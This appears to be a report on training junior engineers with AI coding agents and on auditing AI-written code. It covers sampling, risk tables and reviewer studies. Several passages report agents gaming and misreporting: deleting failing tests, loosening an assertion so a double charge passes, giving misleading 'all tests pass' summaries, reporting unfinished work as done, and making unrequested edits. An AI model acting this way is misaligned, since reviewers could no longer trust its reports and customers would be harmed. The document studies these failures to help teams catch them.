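Working code is a poor substitute for this conversation. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of a student's program barely predicted how well they understood it. Students who already knew more about web programming did better on the first task with the chatbot, but not with the agent. A manager who counts merged changes will therefore have trouble seeing which newcomers are learning. There is little direct evidence for explaining code afterwards, because only two people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had the assistant write code first and then asked it questions.

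**Finding planted faults.** The faults should be planted in a copy of the code that nobody can release. The newcomer first learns the team's review procedure, then looks for textbook faults, and later for ones that depend on the business, such as a test that an agent has rewritten without reporting it. Six reviews with five faults each give 30 faults by the end of the 90 days. If the newcomer finds 20, the 95% interval for their long-run detection rate is 0.49 to 0.81, which is precise enough to identify someone who needs help but not to rank newcomers.

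The University of Manchester does something similar with real code changes. Adrian Harwood, who runs its research software engineering department, told Stokel-Walker that part of the job is now teaching juniors "how to police the tool". Juniors never work on a project alone, and senior engineers review their pull requests and point out problems the juniors may not yet have the experience to see.

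The AI agent's permissions widen over a new engineer's first three months. In the first month, the agent can read the code, explain it and suggest edits, which the engineer accepts one file at a time. In the second, it can also run tests and commands in a private copy of the code, and in the third it can work alone for longer. It has no access to payments or releases throughout.

A little evidence supports accepting AI edits one file at a time. The seven students who did so in Balepur and colleagues' experiment scored 78% on questions about their code, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. But the seven already knew more, and even they understood less than the average chatbot user. The stronger reason for formal limits is that trust tends to grow through habit. One Anthropic engineer compared using Claude to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes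 and eventually for the daily commute. A new engineer may come to rely on an assistant for routine work long before they can tell when its output is wrong.

### Who pays to train juniors

An employer that trains a junior engineer pays the junior's wages and gives up some of its senior engineers' time, and if the junior leaves after two years, a competitor gets much of the benefit. Juniors used to offset some of this expense by doing routine work that agents can now do. Each employer can save money by leaving the training to others. If many did so, the resulting shortage of senior engineers would take years to appear. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) points out that nobody expects a junior whose learning suffered in 2025 to do senior-level design work until 2030–2035.

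While Anthropic and others hired a smaller share of juniors, a few companies announced far more internships. Shopify said in September 2024 that it would take 1,000 engineering interns the following year (Lewis, 2024, *Shopify to Hire 1,000 Engineering Interns for 2025, Applications Open*). Thawar has since written that Shopify is hiring 1,000 again. He thinks young engineers ask useful questions and have fewer habits to unlearn. One intern saved the company about $600,000 a year by deleting six lines of code. Thawar also calls a four-month internship the best technical interview he knows, so part of the expense of an internship is a hiring cost.

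In Thawar's experience, senior engineers' time has always been the scarce resource. Shopify's coding agent, River, works only in public Slack channels, and in one month about 5,900 employees used it in 4,450 channels. Interns can read how experienced people set up a problem, correct the agent and make mistakes, but Thawar insists that this doesn't replace working through a hard problem with a senior engineer. Senior engineers can also review private sessions quickly. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), they spent about 12 minutes on the records of each junior's AI-assisted debugging.

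Shopify stopped taking new students from a Californian university into its Dev Degree, which combines study with work, according to The Logic. A source told the outlet that staff seemed not to know how to assess or manage those interns now that AI does so much of the work. Thawar says the company is still working out how to evaluate people, and he doesn't say how many interns get permanent jobs.

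In September 2025, the internet security company Cloudflare announced a goal of hiring up to 1,111 interns during 2026, a number that refers to its 1.1.1.1 internet service. Information Age reported that the company, which had around 5,000 staff, had usually taken about 60 interns a year. *Help build the future* (Russell, Knecht and Cheong) says that interns stay for about 12 weeks, work in the office several days a week and each have a mentor. Their pay is close to an entry-level salary. Cloudflare (2025) presents the plan as both training for a generation that struggles to find work and a way to learn from people who grew up building with AI.

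The programme's 1,111 interns work for 12 weeks each, which is equivalent to only about 256 people working for a year, or 5% of the staff. If each intern gets four hours of mentoring a week, the programme still takes about 53,000 hours of mentors' time, the working year of some 29 full-time employees. Only some of the interns are future engineers, because others work in departments such as marketing and law.

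An internship of three or four months ends at about the same time as the 90-day plan, well before anyone becomes a senior engineer. These programmes will add to the supply of senior engineers only if enough interns move into permanent jobs with continued teaching, and neither company promised a number in its announcement. Other employers can judge their own programmes by how many trainees, after two years, still work there and can review an agent's work without help.

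### The case that hand-coding will matter less

Some engineers think the worry about skills is misplaced. Most programmers stopped managing a computer's memory by hand when newer languages did it for them. An Anthropic engineer objected that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will go back to how it was. Another admitted losing skills but expected to recover them if they were needed. A student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment asked what the point was of learning something AI could build.

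Some evidence supports them. The German apprentices did much better with AI on work they had never trained for, and students taught with AI did well as long as they could keep using it. In the large study of Claude Code sessions, people outside software succeeded almost as often as programmers. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, of whom 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and some had learned new skills in the process. The experiments that found harm used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind current ones, and better agents leave fewer errors for a person to catch.

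The comparison with older programming languages is weaker than it looks, though, because the software that translates those languages follows fixed rules, so engineers can rely on it without reading its output. An agent has to interpret incomplete requests, and it can misinterpret them even when its code has no bugs. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", something only an experienced person would have recognized as a problem.

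Yao argues that losing a routine skill does little harm as long as the tool is always available and reliable, but does harm when the tool is unavailable or can't handle the task. He cites a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI, they found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. But customer support workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they started using it, so people don't lose skill in every job.

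The sceptics are probably right that writing code from memory will matter less. Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz partly because they expect this too. The case for practising reading and debugging is stronger, because students who already knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better. The unaided tasks in the 90-day plan therefore involve finding faults rather than writing programs from scratch.

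However, none of these experiments tested whether people who practise without AI later catch more of an agent's mistakes at work. An employer can start to find out by checking whether newcomers who need few hints on the unaided tasks find more faults than the others in the planted-fault reviews. If they don't, and this holds for several groups of newcomers, the employer should drop the unaided tasks and spend the time on reviews.

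## Deciding how much AI-written code a person must check

Practice with planted faults prepares an engineer to check an agent's work, but a team whose agents finish dozens of changes a day still has to decide which ones a person will look at. The case for human audit rests on four premises:

1. Agents make mistakes.
2. Some of these mistakes are costly.
3. Automated checks miss some of the costly ones.
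4. Someone has to answer for the result.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports fairly well the premises usually used to argue that a person must audit whatever agents produce. But those premises justify a narrower duty than reading everything.

### Agents make mistakes, and so do people

The largest count of problems in AI-written code comes from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026). They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects, including only commits that listed one of five AI assistants as an author in the version history. They checked the code before and after each commit with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it and flag patterns that tend to cause trouble. About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem, ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

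Most of the problems were minor. Of the 484,366 that the tools flagged, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break anything. Only about 0.5% of commits introduced an error that could make the program fail, and 1.7% introduced an insecure pattern. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 99 flagged problems and found that about 86% were real and the rest were false alarms.

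Liu and colleagues had no human-written code for comparison. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written functions and files with older human code of similar size from the same projects. A scanner raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 for human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52 per 1,000 lines. AI did worse than people in C and JavaScript and better in Java and Python.

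Mao and colleagues identified AI-written code from comments in which developers mentioned using AI, mostly ChatGPT, up to the end of 2025. Those developers had chosen what to keep and had probably edited some of it, so the result may not apply to agents that write whole changes. But there is reason to audit agents' code even if it is no worse than people's. Engineers reviewed each other's code long before agents existed, and if they now merge five times as many changes at the same error rate, they also merge five times as many faults.

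### What the mistakes cost

The damage varies widely. In one project in Liu and colleagues' data, the maintainer removed an unused variable the day after an agent added it. In another, Firecrawl, an agent's code referred to a variable that didn't exist, so the program failed whenever it reached that line, and the repair took 42 days. In a Microsoft project, Copilot wrote code that built a database query directly from text that a user could supply. This flaw could have let an attacker read or change the data, and it stayed in the code for several weeks.

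At the time of the study, 22.7% of the tracked problems were still in the code. Agents also repair old problems, and they removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. These figures don't measure the damage, because a flaw can sit in a program for years without hurting anyone.

When developers describe problems that AI has caused, they mention rework more often than security. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied technical debt, the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later, by surveying 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewing 20 of them in September. Of the 109 people who described a problem that AI had caused, 33 mentioned rework and only four mentioned security. One team spent two days debugging an AI-written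 module before giving up and rewriting it. The researchers recruited through social media and professional networks, and they couldn't verify the incidents.

The evidence on maintenance is mixed. Mao and colleagues found little difference between AI-written and human-written code in the first week after a commit, but over 30 and 90 days the AI-written code needed more follow-up changes, concentrated in a minority of cases. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 807 projects in which adopting the assistant Cursor brought a temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. Jahan and colleagues cite one study that linked AI to more rework and another that found no significant difference in later maintenance.

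### What automated checks miss

The repository study supports human audit less than it seems to, because the researchers found all those problems with automated tools that any project can use. A team that ran the same tools on each change could have caught the problems while reading very little code, except to sort out false alarms.

Most of the mistakes these tools miss are in code that runs but does the wrong thing, because scanners have no rules for business decisions such as whether an online shop may refund a gift card in cash. In the survey, 59.1% of respondents said that AI tools fail to reflect requirements when they are ambiguous, and 53.3% said the same of complex business logic. One interviewee's agent designed subscription levels without asking what the free one should include. Another interviewee's agent "corrected" unusual behavior that the business had chosen deliberately.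 All 20 interviewees had seen AI make changes that nobody had requested.

Automated checks also stop working if an agent weakens them. One respondent reported that an assistant had deleted a whole set of failing tests.

It is hard to say how common these mistakes are. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) takes the promising approach of collecting commits, across 17 tools, whose messages describe repairs to AI-written code. This can find errors that no scanner recognizes, but only if someone noticed the error and attributed it to the AI in the commit message.

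### Who answers for the result, and whether they check

Nobody can dismiss or sue an agent, so responsibility falls on people and companies. One interviewee said of faults that reach customers, "At that point, we're the ones to blame." But people can answer for work without having inspected all of it. The head of a hospital laboratory answers for thousands of test results by choosing the methods and monitoring the error rates. An engineering manager can similarly answer for AI-written changes by choosing a suitable check for each kind of change and making sure it happens. The manager also needs someone who can explain the code when it fails. That may be difficult, because 16 of the 20 interviewees struggled to work out the reasons behind AI-written code.

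The argument for auditing also depends on people checking when they are supposed to. In the survey, 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-written code before using it, and fewer than 4% said they rarely or never do. But when asked about their methods, 10.2% chose "rarely validate". People may well overstate their diligence in surveys like this one. In addition, 44.5% mostly or completely trust AI-written code without modification, although only four people trust it completely.

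One respondent admitted sending AI-written code to the shared project without review because of a deadline, and one interviewee admitted occasionally sending it without adequate review. Another interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't opened every file. Almost half of the respondents (47.4%) had seen the quality of code review decline.

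Manual review was the most common way of checking, used by 78.1% of respondents, while only 46.0% ran automated tests. Automated tests seem the better first choice for people with so little time, since tests can run on every change with almost no effort. The survey didn't measure how many faults either method caught.

### Reading a week of output

The employment study at Anthropic includes an estimate of how long people would need to read everything their agents write. According to the figures Hochstein lists, reading a week of output would take a person in marketing and communications 12 hours, one in legal, policy and trust 26 hours, and one in finance and accounting 43 hours. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

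The estimate is based on output tokens, the short pieces of text a model produces. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, it covers only interactive sessions, converts each token to 0.75 words and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. At that speed, a person would read about 6.4 million words in 424 hours.

An engineer who spent a full 40-hour week reading would get through 40 / 424 = 9.4% of the output. One who spent 22% of the week reading, or 8.8 hours, would get through 2.1%. The second result is only an illustration, because the 22% is the share of sessions that Anthropic's staff devote to managing agents, not a share of their working time.

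Agents produce far more text than the code that ships, including plans, commands, progress reports, abandoned attempts and several versions of the same file, and nobody needs to audit most of it. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and checking code takes much longer. Suppose 2% of the words end up in merged code. Reading them would take 8.5 hours at the speed of prose, which would fit into a working week, or 34 hours at a quarter of that speed, which would nearly fill one. An employer therefore can't tell from the 424-hour figure whether full review is possible.

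Employers can get a better answer by counting the lines their own team merges in a week and timing a few careful reviews. If the team merges 12,000 lines and a careful reviewer covers 300 an hour, full review takes 40 hours, which is one engineer's entire working week. At the same pace, the interviewee with 65,000 lines would need about 217 hours.

### Reading every line, or the lines that matter

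A team can still read everything if it lets agents write only as much as people can review. One interviewee gives the AI small, specific tasks so that each result is short enough to check easily. This slows the agents somewhat, which is reasonable for software that moves money or controls medical equipment. But even people who read every line miss faults of omission. In the refund task from the interview, there was no incorrect line about gift cards to find because the code didn't mention them.

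Checking by risk makes better use of a person's time, because a fault in a payment system can do more harm than a hundred faults in an internal report. But someone may misjudge the risk. Agents often go beyond their instructions, so a change described as "tidy up the checkout page" may also edit a permission check. The team should classify each change by the files in the finished diff, not by its title. An automatic rule can require a named reviewer for any change that touches payments, permissions or tests. Nine of the 20 interviewees in Bangladesh also restrict what the AI may modify, which makes unexpected edits less likely.

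Eleven interviewees review or refine the agent's plan before it writes any code. A mistaken assumption about the business is easier to spot and correct in a one-page plan than in 600 changed lines. Somebody still has to confirm that the agent followed the plan.

### What a random sample can find

A team that reads only the risky changes needs some way of finding out what it misses in the rest. It can check a random sample of them. If a proportion *p* of changes is faulty and a reviewer checks *n* of them, the probability that the sample includes at least one faulty change is:

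1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each change independently has probability *p* of being faulty, a random sample of *n* changes includes at least one faulty change with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When 2% of changes are faulty, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The reviewer has to check 149 changes to raise that chance to 95%.

The formula treats the changes as independent draws from a large number. Using it to predict what a reviewer will find also assumes that a check always spots a fault. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the faults, *p* is effectively 1%. The chance of finding at least one fault in 50 changes then drops to 39%, and a 95% chance requires 299 checks.

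Checking only a sample of changes lets faults into the product. If a team merges 1,000 changes a week and 2% are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain one of the 20 faulty changes on average, and the other 19 will ship. Sampling helps even less against rare but disastrous faults. If a fault occurs in one change out of 1,000, the team would have to check 2,995 changes to have a 95% chance of encountering it.

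A team can use a sample to measure how well its other checks work. If 149 random checks find nothing, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its changes contain a fault its reviewers would recognize. Smaller samples leave a lot of doubt, so it makes sense to add up the results over several months. For example, one fault in 50 checks is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.4% to 10.5%, by the Wilson formula used earlier for candidates' scores. The sample should include some changes that are one to three months old, because the extra repairs Mao and colleagues found took that long to show up.

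### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Automated tests run the same checks every time, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can put the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass. It is safer for a person to decide on the important test cases, such as "a second refund that takes the total above $100 must fail", before the agent starts, and to prevent the agent from editing them.

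A formal proof shows mathematically that code meets an exact specification for every possible input. Engineers write the specification, such as "the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid", and a proof-checking program checks the proof. An agent can write the proof, and nobody has to read it, because the checker rejects any proof with a gap. A person still has to read the specification, because it may leave something out. A valid proof about the refund limit, for example, would not stop customers from turning gift cards into cash. Proof is most worthwhile where the rules are exact and rarely change, as in encryption.

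A second AI can also review the first one's work. Nine of the 20 interviewees do this, as do some of Anthropic's engineers. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faults. Then only 0.4% of all changes would get through with a fault. Adding another equally good reviewer would reduce this to 0.08% if the two made independent mistakes, but wouldn't reduce it at all if they missed the same faults. Two copies of a model that read the same files will probably miss many of the same faults. A team can test this by planting faults in a copy of the code and counting how many each reviewer finds. It can also give the reviewer information that the coding AI didn't have, such as the finance team's rules or a set of unusual orders.

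### Matching the check to the change

It makes sense to run tests, scanners and an AI reviewer on every change, since they cost little, and to save people's time for faults that would do serious damage, be hard to undo or not show up in testing. The table lists what each kind of change needs in addition to the automated checks.

The ratings are judgements for an ordinary online business. No published study seems to have compared such schemes. If a change fits several rows, the strictest check applies. The discount-code repair, for example, changes a business rule, but it also includes a rewritten test, which someone needs to read line by line.

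| Type of change | Damage if it is wrong | Can the team undo it? | How easy is it to test? | Additional check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, colors, internal documentation | Low | Yes, in minutes | Easy, by looking at it | A random sample |
| Internal report or prototype | Low, unless people base decisions on it | Yes | Fairly easy, against known figures | The person who asked for it tries it; a random sample |
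| New feature, released to a few customers first | Moderate | Yes, by switching it off | Mostly easy | A person reads the plan and the test cases, and skims the diff |
| Reorganizing code without changing what it does | Moderate | Yes, until other work builds on it | Easy if good tests already exist | The old tests must pass unedited; a person reads a sample of the files |
| New or updated outside library | Moderate to high | Usually, but not if it has leaked data | Partly | A person confirms its source and version; release to a few customers first |
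| Tests, scanners and other checks | Hidden, because later faults get through | The edit, yes; the faults it let through, no | Hard | A person reads every line and asks why the check had to change |
| Prices, discounts, refunds and other business rules | High | The code, yes; the payments, often not | Easy once someone has written down the rule | Someone who knows the business approves worked examples; an engineer reads every line |
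| Login, permissions and personal data | High | No, once data has leaked | Hard, because a missing check looks like working code | An engineer reads every line; a second person tries to get in without permission |
| Deleting or restructuring stored data | High | Only from a backup | Fairly easy, on a copy | An engineer reads every line, rehearses on a copy and restores a backup as a trial |
| Encryption, medical doses and other exact calculations | Very high | Often not | Easy to specify, but tests can't cover every input | A specialist reads the specification and the code; formal proof where practical |

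## Reviewing an AI-written change

An engineer should read every line of a change that affects payments, permissions or stored data. Reading works better if the engineer has already decided what the change must do and how it could go wrong, so the review procedure starts with those decisions, before the agent begins work. In the following example, nobody made them.

### A retry that charges customers twice

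An online shop's payment company sometimes takes too long to answer. The shop's software then gives up and shows the customer an error. An engineer tells an agent to "retry the payment call when it times out", and soon gets a pull request with this summary:

> Checkout now tries a payment up to three times if the payment company doesn't respond. I updated the lost-reply test for the new behavior. All 212 tests pass.

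Every sentence is true. The diff changes one function and one test. A minus sign marks a removed line, and a plus sign marks a new one.

```diff
 def charge(order):
-    return payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
+        except Timeout:
+            continue
+    raise PaymentFailed(order.id)

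 def test_lost_reply():
     bank.lose_next_reply()
     checkout(order)
-    assert bank.charges == [order.total]
+    assert order.total in bank.charges
```

A timeout means only that no answer arrived. The payment may have gone through, in which case the new code charges the card again. If all three replies get lost, the customer pays three times and still sees an error.

Payment companies prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the shop sends with its request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the company returns the first result without charging again. The agent's code doesn't send a key, which is the same omission candidates had to find in the refund task.

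The old test would have caught the double charge. The test simulates a successful payment whose reply gets lost, and its last line originally required exactly one charge. The new last line only requires the charge to appear somewhere in the list, so the test passes even if the customer is charged twice.

### Before the agent starts

The one-line request left the agent to decide what a timeout means. A fuller instruction states the goal, the limits, the agent's permissions and some acceptance tests, which are examples that the finished change must satisfy:

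> Goal: a customer whose payment times out shouldn't have to start again, and must never pay twice for one order.
>
> Limits: change only the checkout code. Don't edit existing tests. If one fails, stop and tell me.
>
> Permissions: read the project and run tests against the simulated payment company. Don't use real payment accounts or add libraries.
>
> Acceptance tests: one lost reply leads to one charge. Three lost replies also lead to one charge, and the order shows "payment unknown". A declined card is not retried.

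This takes perhaps ten minutes, mostly to think about lost replies. It is best to write the acceptance tests as code before the agent starts.

Rules that apply to every task can go in a file, often called AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session. Vaughan's (2026) sample file prohibits removing, skipping or weakening a test to get a passing run. It also requires agents to write the pull request description after the last edit and to describe the actual change rather than the planned one. An agent can still break a written rule, so the harness should also block edits to the important tests.

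### Approving the plan and setting stopping points

The agent should first submit a short plan that lists the files it will change, the new behavior and the tests. An engineer who reads "Try the payment up to three times" in the plan can already ask how the shop will know that the first try failed.

The engineer also tells the agent when to stop and ask. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. The most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%).

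For the payment task, it makes sense for the assistant to stop when an old test fails, when it needs to edit anything outside checkout, or when a second attempt at the same repair fails. More frequent stops would probably annoy people. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for supervising agents, reports that 11 of the 21 experienced users surveyed preferred check-ins at key milestones.

Agents also ask permission to run commands or open files, and these actions need separate attention because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the diff. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, as 70% of those aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved actions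 this way, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. That adjustment matters because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Blocking dangerous actions outright is therefore safer than relying on someone to refuse them.

### What to check when the agent has finished

The reviewer is usually a colleague of the engineer who directed the agent. The order of the checks matters because an edited test or setting can make the later checks meaningless.

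1. **Compare the diff with the request.** The reviewer reads the original request and the list of changed files before the agent's summary, and asks about anything that nobody requested. In the example, the request didn't mention tests, so the edited test file already needs an explanation.
2. **Read the edited tests, configuration, dependencies and permissions.** This is the step that finds the double charge. The new last line of the test accepts results that the old one rejected. The reviewer restores the old line and runs the test, which fails because the simulated company has recorded two payments.
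3. **Rerun the checks.** The agent may have run its tests before its last edit, or in a setup that differs from the team's. The reviewer starts from a clean copy and includes the original tests. Rerunning only the tests in the pull request would reveal nothing here, because all 212 really do pass.
4. **Try failure cases.** The reviewer loses one reply, then three, and presses the "Pay" button twice. This would also expose the double charge, even if the project had never had a test for it.
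5. **Have the engineer explain the change.** The reviewer might ask what the customer sees if the payment company takes the money but never answers. An engineer who has only read the summary will probably say that checkout tries again.

To repair the code, the shop creates a key once, saves it with the order and sends it with every attempt. A key created inside the loop would be different each time and would not prevent a double charge. The shop should create a new key only after the payment company confirms that the earlier payment failed, for example because the bank declined the card. The reviewer then repeats steps 2 to 4, because the repair is also an AI-written change.

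Reviewers seem to want the kind of evidence that steps 4 and 5 provide. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes written by people and by AI. For AI-written changes, 55.2% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Unclear ownership was a reason for 29.3% to pause a review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. These answers are self-reported, and experiments suggest that people check less well than they think.

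### How well people find faults

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks missed. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions. They repaired 28 of the 71 faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't repair the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

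In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 the extra checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases but failed to recognize it in five of those. One faulty program added up a customer's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

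Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they repaired the fault and 5.8 on the others. Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Recent experience may also matter. Participants repaired 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came between the failure and the fault. The last figure comes from six people, so it is only a hint that a single success makes reviewers less careful.

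Tests are also hard to judge by eye. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions with AI-written assertions, the lines in a test that state what must be true. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing, and they were equally confident about both. Explanations in plain language didn't improve their accuracy, and poor explanations left them more confident than no explanation at all. Reviewers therefore shouldn't rely on reading an edited assertion. Running the old version against the new code, as in step 2, gives a much clearer answer.

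Labelling code as AI-written doesn't appear to improve review. In the eye-tracking experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues told 32 practitioners that some human-written code came from AI. The participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer when it was more complex, but didn't examine it more thoroughly. The researchers didn't measure how many faults participants found. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment with 385 developers in which labels had no clear effect on whether people accepted a revision, but greater complexity made them accept more incorrect ones. That last result is a good reason to ask agents for small changes.

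### Recurring failures

**Reviewers may take a plausible summary as proof.** In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents often encountered agents that reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. *AI coding agent 的下一步不是更會寫 code，而是更容易被查帳* (ryanvale, 2026), published on a Taiwanese technology site, suggests that each pull request should list the files touched, the commands run, the tests skipped and the remaining risks. For the payment change, "skipped: three lost replies in a row" would be far more useful than "implemented and tested". The list still comes from the agent, so the reviewer has to rerun the commands.

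An agent can alter tests to make them pass by loosening an assertion, skipping a test, widening the range of accepted values, or replacing the function under test with a stand-in that always returns the right answer. Reviewers can search the diff for removed assertions and newly skipped tests, which takes a minute even in a large change.

An agent may change more than it was asked to. If asked to add retries, for example, it may also tidy up the logging and in doing so start writing customers' card details to a file. Even harmless extra changes make the important lines harder to find. The reviewer should have the agent remove them or move them to a separate pull request.

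A model may import a library that doesn't exist, using a name that sounds plausible. Usually the installation fails, but an attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish harmful code under it. The tests may still pass, because the harmful library can also do the job it advertises. Before anyone installs a new dependency, a person should find it in the official registry, check who publishes it and how long it has existed, and see whether the project already has something that does the same job.

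**The volume of AI-written code tires reviewers.** In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it. Only a quarter of the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, and nearly all had accepted AI code that turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases.

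Reviewers may also become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents may have improved, and the study had no measure of code quality to rule this out.

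Human reviewers are commenting less on all code. By June 2026, they made 36% as many comments per changed line on AI-assisted pull requests as on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on those without detected AI use, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 84% of agent-written changes in popular public projects have no visible human review, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

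Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Teams can also limit the number of agent-written changes awaiting review, so that the agents slow down before reviewers get worn out.

### Setting up an AI reviewer

Many teams add a second model to reduce their reviewers' workload. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can review pull requests on GitHub, a site that hosts code. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a team sets this up by connecting the project to Codex's cloud service and turning on "Code review" in the settings. Anyone can then request a review by commenting "@codex review" on a pull request, or the team can turn on automatic reviews for every new one. Codex reads the diff and posts comments as a human reviewer would. It reports only the two most serious levels of problem, P0 and P1, unless the team's guidelines raise other problems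 to those levels. A newer page, OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, also describes a separate security review.

Codex takes its guidelines from AGENTS.md, and follows the copy closest to each changed file. The shop could put this in the payment folder:

```text
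## Review guidelines
- Every request that moves money needs an idempotency key.
  Create it once, save it with the order, and reuse it on retries.
- Treat any edit that makes an existing test accept more results as P1.
```

*Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Codex reviewers with written rules like these found 98% of the violations they were meant to find, compared with 58.3% for a baseline. The tests measured only whether Codex noticed what the rules described, so the result doesn't extend to faults the rules don't cover. Srikanth recommends starting with two or three narrow rules and trying them on a change that breaks a rule, a similar one that is safe, and an unrelated one. Codex should comment only on the first.

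Reviewers should write their own comments before they see the AI's. In an older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), ChatGPT's reviews missed more than half of the planted problems on average, and developers who saw those reviews first found hardly any problems beyond the ones listed in them. Developers may resist working in this order. At WirelessCar, a Swedish company, they generally preferred to start from the AI's review, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025).

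AI-written patches should go to the author of the change. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial at Meta in which showing these patches to reviewers increased the time they spent looking at each diff by 5.5%. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches too. The increase disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

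Results depend heavily on the kind of fault. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs, but they also rejected 14% of correct programs when asked to explain their verdict, and 16% when asked to suggest a repair as well. If 20 of a company's 1,000 changes were faulty, a reviewer that rejected 14% of correct changes would catch nearly all 20 but raise about 137 false alarms, and people would soon learn to ignore it.

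*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found the opposite pattern with more realistic faults. The study used 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the project and run code.

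| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 6% at every level |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 6–9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 6–20% |

More effort helped all three models, although Sonnet's improvement fell just short of significance on the researchers' main test. Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium effort, where a review cost about nine cents.

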